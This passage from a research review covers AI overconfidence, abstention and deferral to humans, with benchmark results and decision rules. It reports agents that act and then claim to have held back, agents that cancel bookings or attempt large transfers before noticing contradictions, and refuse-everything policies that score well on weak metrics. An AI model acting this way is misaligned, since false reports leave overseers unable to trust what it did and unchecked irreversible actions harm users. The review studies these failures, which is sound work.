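The poor decisions in the contract experiment therefore came mainly from inaccurate estimates. A model that accepts tasks when it estimates at least a 75% chance of success will accept one it has a 40% chance of solving if it estimates that chance at 80%. The problem was different in the MIRROR test, where models kept answering in their weak areas even after seeing their own scores. Perhaps models are more likely to act on their estimates when the prompt asks for them and states the penalty for failure.

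### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked on the task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agent got to know the task. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on the ones they would fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

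In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated whether it would succeed. Before the attempt, an estimating agent could read only the task and the existing code. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). None of the estimating agents could run the tests. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

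| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The estimates for finished patches were 2 to 3.5 times the actual success rates. All three models also distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the patch. With only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped.

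Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case where the patch failed, the agent that saw only the task had estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%.

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. A rule that stopped an attempt when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped both kinds. Claude's average estimate dropped to 17%, below its actual success rate, and a fresh agent then gave the finished patches a 61% chance of success.

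Final estimates are much more informative in some other settings. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on long research questions, most of which required searching the web. The models' stated confidence at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty in the study scored above 0.60. The models often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence at the halfway point often concerned a search that would not produce the answer.

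On command-line tasks, earlier actions change the computer, which makes it harder to start afresh. Three models tested on these tasks had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. For research questions, Li, Yu and colleagues found that letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway. The agents were still far too confident, with final confidence averaging 65% and a success rate of about 31%.

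The research agents may have judged their final answers more accurately than the patch reviewers judged patches because the agents had more feedback. A research agent can find a page that confirms its answer, and an agent at a terminal sees what its commands do, but the patch reviewers could only read.

Asking an agent to report its uncertainty in more detail may also interfere with its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate across five benchmarks and five models fell from 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

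### Asking a reviewer to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search a patch for bugs before estimating whether it worked. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points for all three models, but more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

One patch that failed had added a single line meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

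A prompt like this can also lower all of a model's estimates without making them more informative. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, and rescaling its original estimates with a formula improved calibration far more than the prompt did. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that these two models were detecting faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

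Consulting several models would not have helped much, because they tended to make the same mistake, as the members of an ensemble do. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempts on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Does the problem shrink as models improve?

GLM-5.2, the most capable model in the terminal experiment, was the least overconfident. It made the highest forecasts on both benchmarks, but it also solved more tasks, so its results were closer to its forecasts.

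In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence changed too little with difficulty. Psychologists had already found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people.

Suppose a model's forecast of its own success rate is always 40% plus half of the true rate. On tasks it solves 20% of the time, it forecasts 50%, which is 30 points too high. On tasks it solves 80% of the time, it forecasts 80%, which is correct. A more capable model that follows the same formula will look better calibrated on the same test without being better at judging its own limits.

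Some of the improvement is real, though. Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models guessed about equally well, scoring 54% and 53%. But the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for the reasoning models and 15 for the chat models, and differences in accuracy can't explain that.

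Other comparisons also show better calibration in newer models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reports that the two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their capability increased, and they tended to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

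Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, including agents that use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has stagnated or, in some cases, worsened. The most accurate agent scores 80% and has an AUROC of 0.54, while the least accurate scores 17% and has an AUROC of 0.57. A stronger model's remaining failures may be subtler and therefore harder to foresee.

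*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2026 on controlling a simulated household robot, and all eight were still generally overconfident. Their forecasts before starting separated successes from failures better than those in the SWE-bench Pro study, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87. Claude Haiku 5.5 was better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, a higher-tier model, both at the tasks and at judging its own progress.

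Some of the errors were basic. In one run, the simulation made the robot drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view and the robot's hunger had not changed.

### Training a model to forecast its results

A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this internal information is well calibrated but almost unrelated to stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Clearer instructions can also help. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that coding agents were better calibrated on four scientific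 tasks when given more information about which specialist model to use and how to run it.

Developers can also train the forecasts directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, each statement earned

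reward = 1 − (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average for stating 20%, but only 0.35 for stating 90%.

Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each combined with a reward for completing the task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have almost no calibration error.

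Discrimination also improved over the first three steps, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But an agent can score well on this measure by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail. Suppose it makes six attempts at an easy task and succeeds five times, then six at a hard task and succeeds once. If it states 83% confidence for every attempt at the easy task and 17% for every attempt at the hard one, its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt has the same confidence.

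Training mostly improved the agent's ability to tell which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step every time. After training, its first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, so it had learned to recognise, before getting any feedback, some of the tasks it would fail. For telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved it significantly.

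The training method, which compares six attempts at a task, helps explain why. When all six fail, the reward lowers confidence for the whole task without distinguishing one attempt from another. In a second game, TextWorld, the trained agent did become better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Both results come from a small, older model that failed most of its tasks, so a stronger agent might learn more.

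Knowing which tasks will fail is useful for handing hard ones to a person before work begins, but deciding whether to accept a particular result requires a model to judge finished attempts. Larger models seem to be better at this. Suvarna and colleagues gave their three models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had them pick the one most likely to have worked. Picking at random would succeed 42% of the time and picking perfectly 85%. GLM-5.2 succeeded 65% of the time and the two small models 54% and 55%. On one Terminal-Bench task, only one of the 32 attempts had worked, but Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 successful.

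## Why models answer or act when they should abstain

Some questions have no proper answer, because a fact is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows. Estimating the chance of success makes no sense for these questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that abstaining well therefore requires judging both whether the model's answer is right and whether the question should get an answer at all.

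In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong one. That question has a correct answer, but some questions can't be answered from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog's owner who writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated.

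Developers usually try to catch both problems with one threshold, so that the model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in a correct answer about a capital city, 40% in a dissertation title it invented, and 90% in a dose of 100 mg. Its confidence in the dose is high because it has assumed the dog weighs 20 kg and the multiplication is easy. A threshold of 60% blocks the title but not the dose, and a threshold high enough to block the dose also blocks the correct answer.

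Wagner tested five small open models on questions from the SelfAware collection, about half of them unanswerable. One set of scores used the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, the usual measure of confidence. Another used the model's internal activity after reading the question. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| What the score had to separate | Confidence in the answer | Internal activity |
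|---|---|---|
| Right answers from wrong ones | 0.64–0.84 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Answerable questions from unanswerable ones | 0.54–0.67 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but poorly whether the question was answerable. The near-perfect scores for internal activity are less impressive than they look, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A simple classifier that saw only which words were in the question scored 0.87.

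Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word classifier's score fell to 0.59, and the score for internal activity fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. The score for confidence was between 0.50 and 0.58, so the models were about as confident when answering questions with a false assumption as when answering sound ones.

Telling a model to look for false premises didn't solve this. Llama 3.1 8B challenged no false premises with an ordinary prompt. When asked to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. About a quarter of the questions in the full collection have a false premise, and at that rate only 30% of its challenges would be justified. Using the internal signal to decide when to give the prompt would raise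 that share to 50%, but the model would then catch only 42% of the false premises.

Wagner also tried a policy with two thresholds, one for confidence and one for answerability. With the same limits on both kinds of error, Llama 3.1 8B gave 12 of the 16 correct answers it was capable of, compared with 5 when it used confidence alone, though the sample is small. A score that combined both signals did slightly better, with 13, so a single score can be enough if it draws on more than confidence.

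### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models answer even when unsure because most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with confidence *p* in its answer therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains invented facts.

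Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

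Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test correctly and has a well-calibrated 25% confidence in each of its guesses on the other 40.

| | Guesses on all 40 | Abstains on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 points | 60 points |
| Penalty of 3 points | −20 points | 60 points |

Under ordinary grading, the model that guesses scores higher despite giving 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few special tests for invented facts will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want established tests such as SWE-bench to penalise wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do well at every level of caution.

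The errors begin in the first stage of training, before grading plays a part. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will produce some false statements even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They use the grading argument to explain why later training doesn't replace those errors with "I don't know".

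The argument holds for a test-taker that maximises its score. Whether it applies to real models depends on how developers train them. A leaderboard cannot change a model directly, but developers may choose methods that improve the model's ranking, or train it with similar all-or-nothing rewards.

### Reasoning training and abstention

If the incentive argument is right, training that rewards only correct answers should make models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions called for abstention for six reasons:

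- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the situation described lacks a necessary fact
- the user's meaning is unclear

A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it gave a partial answer.

The most direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics problems with essential information removed, although reasoning training is meant to improve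 mathematical performance. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering. The reverse was true of the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small comparison study.

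The reasoning models often identified the missing information, typically within the first quarter of their reasoning, and then carried on. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with no rate given for the first 16. Models frequently identify the omission, assume a rate and report an exact price. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise in its reasoning, it still answered more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

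Incentives explain well why a model answers even when it has detected a gap in its knowledge, because all it lacks is an incentive to abstain. Explicit permission to abstain has a large effect. When Li and Gu added two sentences telling Qwen3-4B to answer if a question was answerable and abstain if not, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%.

Other parts of the failure need a different explanation. Tülu 3 became much worse at identifying questions with missing facts during its first stage of further training, which used example conversations and no rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. On the Reddit questions, Wagner's models couldn't reliably tell false premises from true ones even when the prompt invited them to object. Penalising wrong answers would make such a model more cautious, but would not by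 itself teach it which questions require caution.

### Agents that act too soon

A language model that only answers questions can at worst give a bad answer, but an agent can also cancel a booking or send money, and it may discover only after starting a task that it should have stopped. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs only by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

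The pairs cover eight kinds of problem. An agent can detect the first five from the request and the list of tools, but has to start work to discover the other three.

| Reason to abstain | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | 51% |
| The request could mean several actions | 39% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| The action could do disproportionate harm | 36% |
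| No available tool can do the job | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | 56% |
| Sources of information conflict | 28% |
| A danger comes to light during the work | 55% |

Agents were best at abstaining when they lacked a working tool, perhaps because this makes the task harder to finish. An agent can still easily finish a task when the evidence conflicts. In one task, a file's own data dated a policy document to 2024 while an official registry dated it to 2025, and an agent could pick either year and write the briefing.

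The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. Claude was the only model better at abstaining than at acting. The 17 models averaged 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for abstaining.

Abstention improved across generations of Claude and Gemini, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining than older ones. All the models tested had come out by May 2026, so the scores may not hold for current models.

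When an agent needed to abstain, it did so clearly in about 60% of runs. In another 18%, it took no harmful action but didn't say it was refusing, which counted as a failure. Some users would accept that outcome, but others might assume the task was done. In about 20% of runs, the agent went ahead as if nothing were wrong.

In the remaining 3% of cases, which are the most worrying, the agent carries out the action and then claims to have held back. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. In a related failure, the agent discovers the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

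The agents were no more careful on tasks where a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

### Robots and ambiguous instructions

Robots face the same decision with physical objects. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 images from robotics collections with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Six models that process images and text, one of them designed for robots, described what they would do. The table gives the average share of instructions on which they abstained.

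| Problem with the instruction | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | Hand over a rubber duck when there isn't one | 41.3% |
| The choice is a matter of taste | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 25.0% |
| The instruction contradicts itself | Hand over a block without touching it | 23.7% |
| The robot lacks the ability | Say whether an orange smells bad | 17.9% |
| The instruction is too vague | "Move that over there" | 12.0% |
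| The premise is false | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 11.6% |
| The action is impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 9.3% |
| Several objects fit the description | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 2.6% |

The models seem to abstain most often when they can find nothing to act on. If several objects fit the instruction, they pick one. GPT-5.4's most common failure in one analysis was choosing an arbitrary target without asking. More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and on 9.8% with the most reasoning.

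The 2.6% figure probably overstates the problem. If two red bowls are identical, picking up either one may be fine, and a robot that asked which one to pick up would soon become annoying. A request to turn off a monitor that is already off is also mostly harmless. Picking the wrong one of two medicine bottles could do harm, but the study did not grade instructions by how harmful a wrong guess could be. The models were also prompted to respond with what they would do to complete the task, which may have made them less likely to stop.

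When Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt to include a policy on when to abstain, the abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Google's robot model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show that the problem is nearly solved.

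### Tests that blanket refusal cannot pass

A test of abstention needs both cases where the system should act and cases where it should not. If the test has equal numbers of each, a system that refuses every case still earns half marks. Liu and colleagues remove this reward for refusing everything by scoring matched pairs.

| Policy | Score if every case calls for abstention | Score on an even mix | Score on pairs |
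|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always refuse | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |

An agent that ignores the content of a task and acts with probability *q* passes a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. To do better, an agent has to tell the two tasks apart.

The tasks in a pair should also differ only in the detail that determines whether the system should abstain. Otherwise a system could score well by recognising a style of question, as the word classifier did on SelfAware. If the system can act, the test has to check its actions as well as its final message, because post-hoc abstention looks like restraint when only the message is read.

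Recall and F1 can make a system that abstains too often look better than it is. Recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified. F1 is their harmonic mean. A system that refuses everything has perfect recall. If half the cases call for abstention, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67, which could pass for a decent result. Reporting how often the system abstains unnecessarily makes the problem obvious.

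### Training models to abstain

The most direct way to test the incentive argument is to change the incentive during training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for success, *c* points for a safe alternative such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. Subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*), the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with *c* as the threshold.

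Standard reinforcement learning often failed when models were rewarded for abstaining. Suppose a model at the start of training succeeds in 10% of its attempts and earns 0.4 points for abstaining. Trying earns 0.1 points on average, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. Soon it hardly tries and has no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues found that models ended up always taking the safe option in a maze, in mathematics and in Minesweeper. They prove that the training signal fades as a model settles on any single outcome.

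Their solution is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of the probability of success falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training to maximise it strongly pushes a model to try, even if the model always abstains.

One Qwen3-4B model was trained with several levels of *c*, each with its own instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of those errors became abstentions. The model can have solved at most 17.8% of the problems with that instruction, so it abstained on at least 73%.

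That is strong evidence that rewards affect guessing, but the model's decisions about when to answer were still imperfect. At this setting *c* was 0.8, so a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and maximised the original reward would answer only when that chance was at least 80%. At most about two-thirds of this model's answers were right. Part of the gap may come from the new formula, which does not set exactly the same balance.

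The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead rewards models for both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. A developer can then set a confidence threshold for answering. Arora and colleagues found that their own method gave more correct answers and fewer errors than this one. Their method also suits tasks with many steps, which have no single answer to rate for confidence. In Minesweeper, a reward for surviving without finishing the board cut the share of games that ended on a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. It also raised the share of completed boards from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because safer moves kept more games winnable.

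The training partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the mathematics model's average F1 for abstention was 0.677 under the most cautious instruction, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. But a model that refuses every question can also score an F1 of about 0.67, so this figure is hard to interpret without the rate of unnecessary abstention.

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had identified that information was missing. Abstention on questions that called for it rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Simply penalising long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points.

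Li and Gu needed only the payphone problem. They trained each model to respond without the two-sentence prompt as it would have responded with it, and made just ten updates. When they restored the missing rate and trained on that version, the improvement vanished, so the model was learning from the gap in the problem. The results for Qwen3-4B include the cost:

| | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
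|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the prompt, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The payphone training looks best on a test in which more than half the questions are unanswerable. It adds 39.1 percentage points on those questions and loses 3.5 on the others, so it increases the total number of correct responses only if more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. For the prompt alone, the threshold is about 1%. If 2% of a service's questions were unanswerable, the training would prevent about 8 invented answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 34 correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if an invented answer did more than four times as much harm as a missing one.

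## When to act and when to hand the decision over

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on how much worse an error is than a handover. The engineer C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule in 1970, and Ruggieri and Pugnana trace much of the later work on abstaining systems back to it. Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of handing over. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so the system should act when

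(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. If an error costs 100 and a handover costs 5, the cut-off is 95%. Acting costs 1 on average at 99% confidence and 10 at 90%. At exactly 95%, the two options cost the same.

The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but a system has only its own estimate. Suppose it estimates a 96% chance of being right on each of a group of cases, but gets only 75% of them right. It calculates an expected loss of 4 per case from acting, which is less than the loss of 5 from handing over, so it acts. The actual average loss is 25. Raising the cut-off to 97% would prevent these decisions, but the system would also hand over every case whose 96% estimate is accurate. Overconfidence of this size is common in language-model agents.

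Somebody also has to set the costs, which Ruggieri and Pugnana say depend heavily on context. Two errors on the same task can have very different costs. If calling a malignant tumour benign costs 1,000, calling a benign one malignant costs 50, and handing the case over costs 5, the system needs 99.5% confidence to report "benign" but only 90% to report "malignant".

Chow's rule in this form also assumes that the helper is always right. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a version for a helper who is right with probability *q*. Handing over then costs *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the system should act when *p* is greater than *q* − *c*/*L*. With the original costs, the cut-off is 85% for a helper who is right 90% of the time and 75% for one who is right 80% of the time.

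### The share of cases handled

A higher confidence cut-off usually lowers the error rate among the cases a system handles, but it means the system handles fewer cases. Research on selective prediction studies this trade-off. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of cases the system handles, and the selective error rate, the share of those it gets wrong.

In an invented example, a well-calibrated system receives 1,000 cases. It has 99% confidence in 500 of them, 97% in 200, 80% in another 200 and 60% in the last 100. The penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a handover, and the helper is always right.

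| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 91 | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| 80% | 90% | 51 | 5.7% | 5,600 |
| 97% | 70% | 11 | 1.6% | 2,600 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| Hands over everything | 0% | 0 | – | 5,000 |

Chow's 95% cut-off accepts the top two groups and gives the lowest cost. Many developers set a target instead. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two versions. One limits the error rate and maximises coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimises errors.

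A system can meet a limit on its error rate while still acting on cases it should hand over. A manager who allowed 6% errors would choose the second row, which costs more than twice as much as the third. The 200 cases at 80% confidence cost 20 each to act on and 5 each to hand over, but the easy cases keep the average error rate low. Setting a minimum coverage makes more sense when staff are scarce. If people could take only 100 cases, the second row would be the best available.

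To reach a target coverage of 70%, developers find the confidence level that 30% of cases fall below. They use labelled cases from outside the training data, because a model tends to be too confident about examples it has trained on.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one, even if the system's probabilities are not calibrated. A system could act when the set has one answer and hand the decision over when it has several.

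Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, illustrates abstention with a classifier that labels tumours as benign or malignant. The same task can show how the conformal method works, here with invented numbers:

1. Take nine tumours that played no part in training and whose true diagnosis is known. This is the calibration set.
2. Score each one by subtracting the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high score marks a bad prediction. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.65 and 0.90.
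3. Choose how often the set should contain the truth, say 80%. Multiply this by the number of calibration cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 80% of 10 is 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.65.
4. For a new tumour, include every diagnosis that would score 0.65 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%.

If the classifier gives a new tumour a 92% chance of being benign, the prediction set contains only "benign" and the system can act. If it gives 58% to benign and 42% to malignant, the set contains both, and the case goes to a doctor.

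The guarantee assumes that the new tumour and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the ten could have arrived is equally likely. The new tumour's score is then equally likely to take any rank from first (lowest) to tenth. If it ranks in the first eight, it is no higher than 0.65, so the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will produce more sets with both answers.

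With nine calibration cases, the method can guarantee 95% only by including both diagnoses every time, because it would need a tenth score and there are only nine. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration cases for 95% and at least 99 for 99%.

The promised 80% is an average over all cases, and the decisions a system makes alone can be wrong much more than 20% of the time. Suppose that out of 100 tumours, 60 get a single diagnosis and 40 get both. A set with both diagnoses always includes the correct one, so if the method misses the correct diagnosis in 20 cases, all 20 are among the 60. A third of the automatic decisions are then wrong, although the guarantee holds. A developer who wants to limit errors among automatic decisions has to measure them separately.

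Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because cases from a new source are not exchangeable with the old ones. If a hospital buys a different scanner and half of the true diagnoses now score above 0.65, the sets contain the true diagnosis only 50% of the time. The method has no step to detect this. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new scanner would fix the problem, but someone would first have to notice it and collect the labels.

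### Learning to defer

A system's confidence is only half of what it needs for a handover decision, since a person may find the same case easier or harder. Learning to defer trains the system to predict whether a particular person would do better on a particular case. Here are two invented scans, with the same costs as before:

| | System is right | Doctor is right | Cost of acting | Cost of handing over |
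|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 90% | 99% | 10 | 6 |
| Scan B | 70% | 60% | 30 | 45 |

The system should hand over scan A and keep scan B, even though it is more confident about A. A cut-off based on confidence alone can't produce this result, because any cut-off high enough to hand over A would also hand over B. Scan B might still warrant another test, or a second opinion from someone other than this doctor.

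Doctors may do better than the system because they have information it lacks, such as further test results. To learn when doctors do better, developers need doctors' decisions on cases with known answers, but Ruggieri and Pugnana note that developers usually have only a small sample. They also describe the human expert as a "possibly inconsistent black box", which developers have to take as it is.

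Developers may also need to train a system differently if it will work with a person. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a proof that a model trained to do well on every case may be the wrong one to pair with an expert. If a doctor reads children's scans almost perfectly but struggles with adults', developers should train a small model to do well on adults' scans, even if it makes more errors on the children's scans, which it will hand over anyway. Finding the best division of labour is NP-hard for one simple kind of model, which means that no known method solves every large example both quickly and exactly, so researchers use approximations.

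The model's predictions about the doctor are also reliable only within limits. If developers trained the model on a rested specialist's decisions, it may be wrong about a new colleague on a night shift.

### Handing over partway through

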